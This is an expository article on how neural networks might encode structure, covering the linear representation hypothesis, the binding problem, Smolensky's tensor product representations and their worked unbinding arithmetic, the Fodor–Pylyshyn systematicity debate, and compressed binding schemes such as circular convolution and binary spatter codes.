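# Tensor product and multilinear representations in neural networks, and the linear representation hypothesis

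## What adding concept vectors can and cannot express

Each layer of a language model produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) in the text, and the next layer has only these vectors to work from. The vector that a network holds at one layer for one position in its input is called a *hidden state*. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven large language models whose hidden states range from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers. Those numbers must encode whatever the model needs to continue the text, including which things the text mentions and how they relate to one another, such as who chased whom.

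Researchers have proposed two broad accounts of how a vector could hold this. In the additive account, each concept has its own vector, and the hidden state is the sum of these vectors. In the multiplicative account, the network first combines each content vector with a vector for its position, using a kind of product, and then adds the results. The best-known version of the multiplicative account is Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from 1987. The additive account, known as the linear representation hypothesis, has guided much of the recent work on the internals of language models.

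### The linear representation hypothesis

A vector with two entries is an arrow on a sheet of paper. One with 4,000 entries is an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and the arithmetic stays the same. To encode a concept as a *direction* is to mark its presence by moving the hidden state along one fixed arrow. On the reading that McCoy and colleagues and Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, both write down, the hidden state is the sum of the arrows for all the concepts present:

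h = Σ e(c)

Here c runs over the concepts in the input, and e(c) is the vector for c. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, e(dogs) = [2.0, −0.3] and e(jump) = [0.6, 1.8], so the vector for *dogs jump* is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

To read a concept from a hidden state, researchers often use a *linear probe*, a classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. In the example, the weights 0.48 and −0.16 make a probe for *dogs* that gives about 1 on e(dogs), 0 on e(jump), and about 1 on their sum. The probe works because its weights are perpendicular to e(jump). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that, in general, the probe for one concept has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other concepts, while the concept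 vectors themselves may lie close together. The paper therefore splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that concept vectors add up to the hidden state and that linear probes can read them back, and proves that the second requires more dimensions.

Word analogies gave the idea much of its early appeal. The vector for *king* minus the vector for *queen* is close to *man* minus *woman*, which suggests that gender corresponds to a fixed direction. But such analogies don't hold consistently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one called BATS. Later, linear probes recovered the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places from language models' hidden states. Steering, or adding a vector to the hidden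 state while the model runs, gave causal evidence that such directions affect a model's output. When Anthropic researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, its text turned more often to the bridge. The survey counts 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, all but five of them from 2023 or later.

Those papers do not all mean the same thing by the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes "not one hypothesis but a family", and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on how to formulate it. The weakest version, that networks encode *some* features as directions, is close to unfalsifiable, as Lee and colleagues complain, because anyone can exempt a counterexample after the fact. The sum formula is a stronger claim, so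 it is easier to argue against.

### Two sentences, one vector

Suppose a hidden state is the sum of one concept vector per word. Then *cats chase dogs* is represented by e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs). Addition ignores order, so *dogs chase cats* gets the same vector. For example, if e(cats) = [1, 0], e(dogs) = [0, 1] and e(chase) = [1, 1], both sentences get [2, 2]. No later layer, however complex, can distinguish the sentences, because it receives the same input for both and must return the same output. McCoy and colleagues point out that 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would also share a vector, as would *If P, then Q* and *If Q, then P*.

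The objection that adding word vectors loses how the words are related is older than current language models. *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) illustrates it with *John drank wine* and *Wine drank John*, which have the same sum. In *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015), Gallant and Okaywe note that the vector for a smart girl who saw a gray elephant also fits a smart elephant who saw a gray girl. Addition also fails to distinguish repeated items. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* gives the example of a scene with a little star and a big star, whose separate star vectors merge into one term because star + star = 2 star.

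Some networks have to store several items and their order in a single vector. A transformer, the design behind most language models, may not need to, because it keeps a separate hidden state for each token and the order could lie in which vector sits where. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks that do need to. The networks copied or reversed sequences of six tokens, using an encoder that compresses the sequence into a hidden state of 256 numbers and a decoder that produces the output from it. Every network reached perfect accuracy. A sum of the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 would be identical to the sum for 2, 7 and 1, so these networks cannot be storing such a sum.

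An obvious patch is to add vectors for the positions as well. Call a piece of content such as *cats* a *filler*, and the position or function it occupies, such as "subject" or "third in the list", a *role*. With fillers a and b and role vectors r₁ and r₂, the patched code for "a in the first role, b in the second" is

a + r₁ + b + r₂

and swapping the fillers gives b + r₁ + a + r₂, which is the same vector. The sum now records that there is a subject and an object, and that cats and dogs are involved. Which is which has gone. Kleyko and colleagues, in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), put the point as an identity, (a + b) + (c + d) = (a + c) + (b + d), and use the field's name for the loss of grouping, the "superposition catastrophe".

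The original transformer added position vectors to its word vectors. This works because the sums a + r₁ and b + r₂, where a and b are word vectors and r₁ and r₂ are position vectors, start out in separate hidden states. If the network then adds the two sums into one vector, with nothing non-linear in between, the pairing of words with positions is lost.

Weighting the words by position captures some of the order that a plain sum loses. With weights 1 and 2, *cats* then *dogs* gives e(cats) + 2e(dogs), while the reverse order gives 2e(cats) + e(dogs). But with weights 1, 2 and 3, a word in third place contributes the same vector as that word in both first and second place. The scheme is also no longer a plain sum, since it multiplies each filler by a number that represents its role.

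### The binding problem

Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists call this difficulty the *binding problem*, the problem of how a brain or network keeps track of which pieces of information belong together. *Binding* is the operation that records which filler occupies which role. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the problem to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961, and its debate in neuroscience to Milner in 1974 and von der Malsburg in 1981. In their example, a system represents a scene by switching on units for colours and units for shapes, so a red apple beside a green pear switches on the same units as a green apple beside a red pear.

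Neuroscientists saw the binding problem as a gap in their understanding, since people plainly do bind. Greff and colleagues saw it as a defect in artificial networks and blamed it for the networks' failure to generalise as humans do. Six years later, McCoy and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces hidden states that bind roles to fillers, though they note that networks often still generalise badly to new combinations.

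### Two repairs and what they cost

One way to distinguish word order while keeping the sum is to treat each pairing of a word and a position as its own concept, with its own vector. *Cats chase dogs* then becomes e(cats-as-subject) + e(chase-as-verb) + e(dogs-as-object), and the reversed sentence becomes a different sum. These *atomic pair concepts* have no parts, so the vector for cats-as-subject is unrelated to the vectors for cats-as-object and dogs-as-subject. The formula h = Σ e(c) still holds, but whether that saves the hypothesis or merely restates it is a separate question.

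If each pairing of a word with a role needs its own vector, the number of concepts becomes what Zhang and McCoy call "hopelessly large" for natural language. For example, 50,000 words and 100 roles would need five million vectors. The hidden state probably has room for that many, though. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k out of m concepts are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read all of them. Going from 50,000 concepts to five million with the same k raises that number by about 43%.

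If atomic pairs have unrelated vectors, what a model learns about *cats* as a subject doesn't help it with *cats* as an object. It needs separate examples of each pair, and it has no vector for a pair that never occurred in training. This is a reason to doubt that language models work this way, but it isn't proof, because a model trained on enormous amounts of text has seen a great many pairs.

A probe's result can also be misleading when the code is atomic. A note on composition and superposition in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a network with one feature for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe for "red" would succeed on this network, although it has no feature for red. If the pair vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the probe can use the sum of the vectors for red circle, red square and every other red shape as its weights, and it will return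 1 for anything red. Similarly, a probe could find "cats" in a code made entirely of unrelated pairs.

The other repair computes the vector for a pair from its parts, by a rule that serves every word. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a simple one. Fix a different matrix for each position, and encode the ordered pair (x, y) as

r = Ax + By

Suppose A copies a two-number vector into the first half of a list of four, and B copies it into the second half. Using the earlier vectors for cats and dogs, and leaving out the verb, *cats* then *dogs* is [1, 0, 0, 1] and *dogs* then *cats* is [0, 1, 1, 0]. A applies to any word vector, so a new word has a subject vector as soon as it has a word vector. A and B can also be two random rotations of the whole space. These work nearly as well, but reading the contents back is noisier because every word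 now takes up two directions instead of one.

Composition also has drawbacks. A rule treats all words alike, so it cannot capture what is peculiar to one word in one role. A tensor product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, so two vectors of length n yield n² numbers, far more than a hidden state of length n can hold without compression. The network must also compute the result, and standard networks usually have no built-in operation for this, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. Binding by itself can also fail to keep separate objects distinct. If a network binds *little* to *star*, binds *red* to *star* and adds the two, the sum equals (little + red) bound to *star*, which could describe either two stars, one little and one red, or a single star that is both.

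### Linear, bilinear, multilinear

A function is *linear* if adding inputs adds their outputs and scaling an input scales its output by the same factor. For example, f(x, y) = 2x + 3y is a linear function of the single input (x, y). Since f(1, 0) = 2 and f(0, 1) = 3, the sum of the two inputs gives f(1, 1) = 2 + 3 = 5.

A *bilinear* function has two arguments and is linear in each when the other stays fixed. Multiplication, g(x, y) = xy, is a simple example. With y fixed at 4, g(2, 4) + g(3, 4) = 8 + 12 = 20, which equals g(5, 4). But g is not linear in both arguments jointly, because doubling both quadruples the result, from g(2, 4) = 8 to g(4, 8) = 32. A *multilinear* function can have any number of arguments and is linear in each when the others stay fixed. Multiplying three numbers is an example. The product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24, and doubling any one of them gives 48, while doubling all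 three gives 192.

An example with single numbers in place of vectors shows why addition alone cannot capture word order. Let cats be 1, dogs 2, subject 10 and object 20. Adding all four numbers gives 33 for both *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats*. Multiplying each filler by its role before adding gives 1·10 + 2·20 = 50 for the first sentence and 2·10 + 1·20 = 40 for the second, because the products depend on which filler is paired with which role.

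A bilinear code is linear in the filler once the role is fixed, so a linear probe trained only to identify the subject can succeed on a multiplicative code. It can succeed just as well on a code that treats each role-filler pair as atomic.

### Three questions for any proposed code

A claim that a network binds roles to fillers requires answers to three questions, because a working probe alone doesn't establish it. The first is whether the structure is recoverable, meaning that a probe or a trained decoder can recover the right filler for each role from the hidden state.

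Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and a probe gives evidence only of formation. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds Av′, a transformed copy of the previous token's vector v′, to each token's vector v. A probe for toxic content could learn to read the copy while the next word depends mostly on the original, and an edit along the probe's direction would then have little effect. To test whether the network uses a representation, researchers can replace the hidden state, or one part of it, and check that the output changes as the proposed code predicts.

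Researchers can also test whether the structure extends to combinations left out of the fit. For example, they can fit the code on sentences in which *scientist* is never the subject, then use it to predict the hidden state for a sentence in which *scientist* is the subject. The fit provides enough information for this prediction if the network composes roles and fillers by a rule, but not if it stores the pairs as unrelated items. McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning on models whose internal code they knew in advance. Their method predicted the missing pairs when the code was systematic and failed when it was not.

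## Smolensky's tensor product representation

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists disagreed over how to model thought. Connectionists used networks of simple units, the forerunners of today's neural networks. Their opponents, who called their view "classical", described the mind as a machine that manipulates symbols. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that connectionist networks lack *constituent structure*, meaning that a network's representation of a complex thought does not contain representations of the thought's parts. Paul Smolensky presented the tensor product representation at a conference in 1987, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, and gave the theorems and proofs in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He wrote in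 the 1990 paper that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument he had evidently seen before it was published.

### What Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from A&B. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes P, so a single rule covers every conjunction, however complicated its parts. The network has a node labelled "A&B" whose activity excites a node labelled "A". The label "A&B" contains "A", but the node has no part that means A, and changing the labels would not change how the network runs.

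Constituents would also explain what they called *systematicity*. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is expected if the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements. A network with an unrelated node for each thought could easily represent one thought without being able to represent the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered trying to fix this with features such as John-subject and Mary-object. Each of these is an atomic concept for a pair, unrelated to the others. The features also don't show which clause they belong to, so *John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally* has the same set of features as *John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary*. A feature for "agent of a loving of Mary" would distinguish the two sentences, but a system with features this specific would need about as many primitive features as a language has sentences.

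They accepted that a network could have constituents if it were wired to implement a classical machine. But in that case, they argued, the classical theory would describe the thinking and the network would just be the hardware. Smolensky wanted networks to have constituents without merely implementing a classical machine. He wrote that networks that merely implemented symbolic systems would tolerate more hardware faults but be "just as brittle".

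### Building the representation

The construction first describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. The string *aba* becomes three bindings: *a* in first place, *b* in second place and *a* in third place. The bindings need no order, because each one includes the position.

Roles can also be defined by a letter's neighbours instead of its position, so that the *b* in *aba* fills the role "between *a* and *a*". But roles based on immediate neighbours give *aaa* and *aaaa* the same set of bindings. Positional roles distinguish those two strings, but they fail when a network has to hold two strings at once, because adding the codes for *ab* and *cd* gives the same total as adding those for *ad* and *cb*. A role such as "has *b* as its right neighbour" distinguishes the two pairs.

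The modeller then assigns a vector f of length n to every filler and a vector r of length m to every role. To bind a filler to a role, the network takes their *tensor product*, written f ⊗ r. This is the n-by-m table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r, also known as the outer product f rᵀ. Finally, it adds the tables for all the bindings:

T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The sum T is the *tensor product representation*, or TPR, of the structure. A network can hold it in nm units, one for each cell of the table. If an entry of f stands for "voiced consonant" and an entry of r for "near the end of the word", the unit for that pair responds to a voiced consonant near the end of the word.

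So a TPR uses both multiplication and addition. The multiplication is bilinear, which gives the code a property that atomic pairs lack. The dot product of two bindings, a standard measure of their similarity, factors into a part for the fillers and a part for the roles:

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

If the vectors for *cats* and *dogs* are similar, then cats-as-subject is similar to dogs-as-subject, and cats-as-object is equally similar to dogs-as-object. What a network learns about one pair can therefore carry over to another. The vocabulary also shrinks from the five million vectors in the earlier example to 50,100.

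The same sum of products was already known as a type of memory. Under Hebb's rule, a network strengthens each connection in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. A network that learns to associate roles with fillers this way has T as its table of connection weights. Smolensky instead represented the products as the activities of units, so that later parts of a network could take the whole structure as input.

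### Unbinding, with numbers

*Unbinding* recovers the filler of a given role from T. Multiplying T by any vector u gives

T u = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · u)

which is a weighted sum of the fillers, where the weight on each filler is the dot product of its role with u. To recover fⱼ alone, the network needs a vector uⱼ whose dot product is 1 with rⱼ and 0 with every other role in use. Mathematicians call these the *dual* vectors of the roles and write the condition as rᵢ · uⱼ = δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Then T uⱼ = fⱼ.

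Take the fillers a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), and the roles r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1). Writing each table row by row, the two bindings are

a r₁ᵀ = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]

b r₂ᵀ = [[3, 3], [1, 1]]

and their sum is

T = [[4, 3], [3, 1]]

The dual vectors are u₁ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (0, 1). For example, r₁ · u₁ = 1 and r₂ · u₁ = 1 − 1 = 0. Unbinding with the duals recovers each filler exactly, while unbinding with the role vectors gives mixtures of the fillers.

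| Multiply T by | Result | In terms of the fillers |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ = (1, −1) | (1, 2) | a |
| u₂ = (0, 1) | (3, 1) | b |
| r₁ = (1, 0) | (4, 3) | a + b |
| r₂ = (1, 1) | (7, 4) | a + 2b |

Swapping the fillers gives a different table, b r₁ᵀ + a r₂ᵀ = [[4, 1], [3, 2]]. The same dual vectors recover the fillers from it, and u₁ now returns b.

A TPR treats fillers and roles alike, so a network can also find which role a filler occupies. The dual vector for a is (−0.2, 0.6), since its dot product is 1 with a and 0 with b. Multiplying the original T on the left by this dual vector gives (1, 0), which is r₁. If a filler occupies two roles, as *a* does in *aba*, this procedure returns the sum of the two role vectors.

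### When unbinding is exact

Smolensky proved that exact unbinding requires each role to have at most one filler and the role vectors in use to be *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. At most m role vectors of length m can be linearly independent.

If the example had a third role, r₃ = r₁ + r₂ = (2, 1), filled by c, then u₁ would return a + c, because r₃ · u₁ is also 1. No other choice of u can fix this, because binding c to r₃ produces exactly the same table as binding c to both r₁ and r₂, and the two cases can't be told apart from the table.

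Unbinding becomes sensitive to errors even before the roles are fully dependent. If r₂ were (1, 0.1), it would point almost the same way as r₁. The duals would be (1, −10) and (0, 10), and unbinding would still be exact in principle. But an error of 0.1 in an entry of the table's second column would change the recovered filler by 1, as much as some of the fillers' own entries. In a trained network, this sensitivity matters more than the theorem because hidden states contain much else besides the structure of interest.

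Using the role vector itself for unbinding is simpler because the network doesn't have to compute duals. The cost is *crosstalk*, the intrusion of other fillers into the answer. When a network unbinds role i this way, the weight of filler j relative to the correct filler is

(rⱼ · rᵢ) / ‖rᵢ‖²

where ‖rᵢ‖ is the length of the arrow rᵢ. If all role vectors have the same length, this ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two roles. It is zero when they are perpendicular, so in that case the simple method returns the right filler up to an overall scale. In the example, the ratio is 1 for unbinding r₁ and 1/2 for unbinding r₂, as the table shows.

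Smolensky also analyzed random role vectors of length 1 in N dimensions. The average size of the intrusion from one role into another is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), which shrinks as N grows. The expected intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler once a structure has about √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1 bindings, or roughly 13 for N = 100 and 26 for N = 400. He notes that this estimate is pessimistic because it adds up the sizes of errors that partly cancel.

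A fixed network can accept strings of any length, and its answers get gradually worse as the strings get longer instead of failing at a hard limit. Smolensky called this *graceful saturation*. It is more useful for recalling a scene approximately than for executing a program in which every symbol must be right.

### Separate slots as a special case

Let the role vectors be *one-hot*, so that each contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. With r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1), the sum in the example becomes

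[[1, 3], [2, 1]]

whose first column is a and whose second column is b. Each role now has its own group of units, and binding a filler to a role means copying it into that group. The roles are perpendicular and of length 1, so they are their own duals, and there is no crosstalk. This is also the position-matrix scheme of Wattenberg and Viégas in the case where each matrix copies its word into a different part of the vector.

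Many networks of the 1980s stored structure in slots of this kind. An early version of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had a group of units for each position in a stretch of text and represented the letter there by features such as a closed loop. The published version used one-hot vectors for the letters as well, so each unit stood for one letter in one position. This code is a set of atomic pairs. Atomic pairs are therefore a special case of the TPR in which no two fillers and no two roles have anything in common.

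A network with seven slots cannot store an eighth letter. Slots also make the first and second positions no more alike than the first and seventh. If neighbouring positions instead have similar role vectors, a network can apply what it learns about a letter in one position to the next. But similar roles are also the most prone to crosstalk.

If the roles are independent, a change of coordinates turns a TPR into slots. Multiplying T from the worked example by a matrix whose columns are u₁ and u₂ gives the slot version, [[1, 3], [2, 1]]. Smolensky concluded that slots and spread-out roles produce the same behaviour if a network's processing is entirely linear, with some qualifications. For instance, damage to individual units affects the two differently, as do learning rules that rely on individual connections. The equivalence fails with non-linear units.

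### Combinations of bindings

In both versions, the bindings simply add up, and this limits what a linear reader can do with the result. Consider the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*, with positional roles. Their TPRs satisfy

T(by) = T(bx) + T(ay) − T(ax)

because each letter in each position appears equally often on both sides. A linear probe that returns 0 for *ax* and 1 for both *bx* and *ay* must therefore return 2 for *by*. No choice of filler or role vectors changes this. The multiplication inside a TPR connects a filler with its role, but it does not connect one binding with another. For a response that depends on a particular combination of bindings, the network needs either a non-linear layer after the TPR or further products inside it.

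### Trees and the cost of depth

Products of more than two vectors arise when a filler or a role has a structure of its own. Take *John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally*. With only the roles agent, verb and patient, a TPR has the defect that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in features such as John-subject. It cannot tell whether John loves Mary or Sally. But each clause can itself be the filler of a larger role, effect or cause:

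(john ⊗ agent + loves ⊗ verb + mary ⊗ patient) ⊗ effect + (bill ⊗ agent + hates ⊗ verb + sally ⊗ patient) ⊗ cause

Unbinding with the dual of *effect* returns the TPR of the first clause, and unbinding that with the dual of *agent* returns John. Exchanging the two clauses gives a different code. Fodor and Pylyshyn had noted that even their enlarged feature sets could not express this contrast between a love that explains a hatred and a hatred that explains a love.

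The same method encodes trees. In a tree whose left branch is *a* and whose right branch splits into *b* and *c*, the role of *b* is "left branch of the right branch". Its code is b ⊗ left ⊗ right, while the code for *a* is a ⊗ left. Smolensky proved that fixed linear maps can extract the left or right branch of a tree, and that another can join two trees into a larger one. In the proof, each position in the tree has its own independent role vector. Each map acts on the whole tree in one step, regardless of the size of the branch it extracts.

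The size of the code grows exponentially with depth. With fillers of length n and role vectors of length m, a symbol at depth d requires n·mᵈ numbers. The roles left and right need only m = 2, so with fillers of length 100, a symbol takes up 3,200 numbers at depth 5 and 102,400 at depth 10. Without some extra device, a network also cannot add the tables for different depths together, because they differ in shape, so it needs a separate block of units for each depth. The blocks for depths 0 through 5 total 6,300 numbers, more than the 5,376 in the largest hidden state that McCoy and colleagues analysed.

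Smolensky called this growth "potentially prohibitive" and left open how to control it. Some existing models already dealt with it by discarding units. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had built a network that learned English past tenses from triples of neighbouring sounds. Its representation is a product of three vectors with many cells missing. David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton's network kept only the cells on the main diagonal of such a product. Later researchers replaced the tensor product with operators that need fewer resources and produce vectors no longer than their inputs. Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* describes the whole family as descended from Smolensky's scheme.

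### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin rejected this answer in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted 1991). They objected that the constituents of a TPR are not present in the network in the way that symbols are present on a tape. Anyone who writes *Jack loves Jill* has also written *Jack*. But a network that holds the T of the worked example has four units with activities 4, 3, 3 and 1, and the vector a = (1, 2) appears nowhere among them. The numbers 3 and 1 match b, but only because the second entry of r₁ is zero. What a network does next depends on the activities its units actually have, so Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a vector no units carry cannot cause anything or explain systematic thought.

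They made the related complaint that a vector has no unique decomposition. In the example, the table [[4, 3], [3, 1]] is a in r₁ plus b in r₂, but with one-hot roles it is also (4, 3) in the first slot plus (3, 1) in the second. The four numbers don't determine which description is correct. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that classical machines are in the same position. A machine divides "Jack loves Jill" into three words, and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", because its designer built it to treat spaces as boundaries. In a network, the connections that perform the unbinding determine the decomposition. This reply seems to me only partly right if the vector alone must settle the decomposition, because the decomposition then depends on both the vector and whatever reads it.

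The reply also makes the question empirical, because the only way to find out how a network divides its vectors is to examine the layers that take them as input.

Smolensky held in his 1990 article that a network's behaviour is caused by interactions among its individual units, which satisfy many soft constraints in parallel. On this view, extracting a branch of a tree is a mathematical relation between two patterns of activity, and the network need not carry it out as a step. The constituents describe the information in the network and help to explain its behaviour, but they are not separate causes of it. Smolensky defended the position at length in a later paper, which McLaughlin (1997) cites in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarised the later position as the claim that mental representations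 are vectors that encode classical trees, and rejected that too.

The equivalence between TPRs and slots counts against the causal objection. In a network with slots, each filler vector occupies its own group of units. A change of coordinates turns this network into one with spread-out roles, and if the processing is linear, both give the same outputs for the same structures. It would be odd to hold that the fillers have causal effects in the first network but not in the second. Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the network with slots merely implements a classical machine, but they would then be conceding that the constituents are present, and the dispute would move to the other half of the dilemma.

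Fodor and McLaughlin's argument about necessity is harder to answer. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent *aRb* (a stands in relation R to b) if and only if it can represent *bRa*, but objected that he could equally well wire one that links *aRb* to some unrelated thought. In the classical picture, they argued, systematicity follows from the architecture, whereas a connectionist has to arrange for it. Guarini answers that this is true of networks in general but not of tensor product networks. Once a network has vectors for a, R, b and the roles, and can multiply and add them, it can form every arrangement. Hadley doubts that any existing connectionist system would pass Fodor and McLaughlin's test if their analysis were correct. McLaughlin put the same dilemma to connectionists again in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

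Guarini's answer works for networks designed to compute tensor products. Most networks learn their representations from data, and nothing in their design guarantees that they will learn TPRs. McCoy (2025) hypothesises that they do anyway, and tests this by fitting TPRs to the representations of trained networks.

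## Compressed binding operators and the case against multiplication

If fillers and roles have 1,000 numbers each, a TPR has a million. A hidden state is far smaller, so a network that relies on tensor products has to use short vectors or compress the TPR. By the early 1990s researchers were designing operators that bind two vectors of length N into a third of the same length. These designs, together with Smolensky's, make up a family called *vector symbolic architectures*.

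Most compressed binding methods use long random vectors for fillers and roles. A space of N dimensions has only N exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with N, as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* explains. A designer can therefore draw a random vector for each new symbol and expect it to be nearly perpendicular to all the others.

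### Circular convolution

Tony Plate introduced *holographic reduced representations* in 1991. They bind by *circular convolution*, written ⊛, which adds up groups of cells from the outer product. If the entries are numbered from 0,

(f ⊛ r)ₖ = Σᵢ fᵢ r₍ₖ₋ᵢ₎

where k − i wraps around, so that in three dimensions −1 counts as 2. Entry k is the sum of all cells whose row and column numbers add up to k or to k + N.

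Take the filler f = (1, 2, 0) and the role r = (2, 1, 0). Their outer product is

[[2, 1, 0], [4, 2, 0], [0, 0, 0]]

Entry 0 of the convolution is 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, entry 1 is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5, and entry 2 is 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. So f ⊛ r = (2, 5, 2), which has three entries instead of the tensor product's nine. Binding a second filler, g = (0, 1, 2), to a second role, s = (1, −2, 0), gives (−4, 1, 0). The code for both pairs is the sum, t = (−2, 6, 2).

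Plate's unbinding operation is *circular correlation*, whose entry i is Σₖ r₍ₖ₋ᵢ₎ tₖ. Applying it to t with the role r gives (2, 14, 2). A perfect answer would be f times the squared length of r, which is (5, 10, 0). Part of the error arises because r overlaps with shifted copies of itself, which mixes shifted copies of f into the answer and adds (4, 2, 6). The other pair adds the rest of the error, (−7, 2, −4).

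To recover a filler from this noisy answer, the system needs a *clean-up memory*, a library of known vectors from which it picks the one most similar to the answer. Suppose the library holds f, g and h = (2, 0, 1). These vectors all have the same length, so we can compare their similarity to the answer using dot products.

| Unbind t with | Result | Dot product with f | With g | With h | Clean-up returns |
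|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | (2, 14, 2) | 30 | 18 | 6 | f |
| s | (−14, 2, 6) | −10 | 14 | −22 | g |

Three numbers can't determine the six numbers in two arbitrary fillers. The clean-up succeeds because there are only three candidates, and with so few dimensions it would fail for many other choices of vectors.

Longer vectors make clean-up reliable, although the answer from unbinding stays noisy. Plate drew each entry at random with mean 0 and variance 1/N, which makes unbinding correct on average. But the error in each entry also has a variance of order 1/N, as *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) points out, so there is about as much noise as signal. In *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) put the error for a single stored pair at 1/2,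 on a scale where answering with all zeros would score 1. Each further pair adds about the same amount of noise. Clean-up still works because most of this noise cancels in a dot product over many entries. With ten pairs and N = 1,000, the cosine between the answer and the right filler is about 0.30, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.03 for an unrelated filler.

A linear probe that scores every candidate filler and picks the highest score can unbind and clean up in one step, because correlation and dot products are both linear. Such a probe could be highly accurate on a convolution code even if unbinding alone returns mostly noise. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether a network stores the full outer product or a compressed version.

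### Elementwise products, binary codes and matrices

Ross Gayler's 1998 *multiply-add-permute* scheme binds two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. If all entries are +1 or −1, every role is its own inverse. For example, binding the filler (1, −1, 1, 1) to the role (−1, −1, 1, −1) gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), and multiplying by the role again returns the filler exactly. When the sum contains several pairs, the other pairs add noise to the recovered filler.

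Pentti Kanerva's *binary spatter codes*, from 1994, use vectors of 0s and 1s and bind two vectors with exclusive-or, which gives 1 wherever they differ. This is Gayler's multiplication with 0 written for +1 and 1 for −1. To combine several bound pairs, the scheme takes a majority vote at each entry, which keeps the result binary.

If a role vector is its own inverse, using it twice in a tree cancels it. Binding a filler to the left branch of the left branch multiplies it by *left* twice, which returns the bare filler. Convolution gives the same result in either order, so the left branch of the right branch has the same representation as the right branch of the left. Applying a *permutation*, a fixed reshuffling of the vector's entries, once per level solves both problems. Permutations can also encode order without role vectors, by reshuffling the first item once, the second twice and so on.

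Permuting a vector multiplies it by a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column. The position matrices of Wattenberg and Viégas, and an earlier scheme by Gallant and Okaywe, allow any matrix. Each role r has its own matrix Mᵣ, and binding the role to a filler f gives Mᵣf.

### The linearly transformed TPR

All of these bindings fit a single formula. A *linearly transformed TPR* writes the table of a TPR out as one long list, multiplies it by a fixed matrix W and adds a fixed vector b:

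h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) fitted a version without b to recurrent networks. They give two reasons for including the transformation. First, it allows a hidden state of any size. A hidden state of 127 numbers, for example, could not hold a plain TPR unless the fillers or the roles had length 1, because 127 is prime. Second, it allows for a network that stores the same structure with its coordinates shuffled, rotated or stretched.

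Each operator corresponds to a choice of W, with b set to zero.

| Binding operator | What W does |
|---|---|
| Outer product | Copies every cell |
| Circular convolution | For entry k, adds the cells whose row and column numbers sum to k or k + N |
| Elementwise product | For entry k, copies the cell in row k and column k |
| A matrix for each role | With one-hot roles, multiplies the column for each role by that role's matrix and adds the results |

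In the last case, the columns of the table are the fillers and W consists of the role matrices side by side, so the result is M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + …. Hiratani and Sompolinsky write the same idea as cₖ = Σ Pᵢⱼₖ aᵢbⱼ, where P holds the entries of W.

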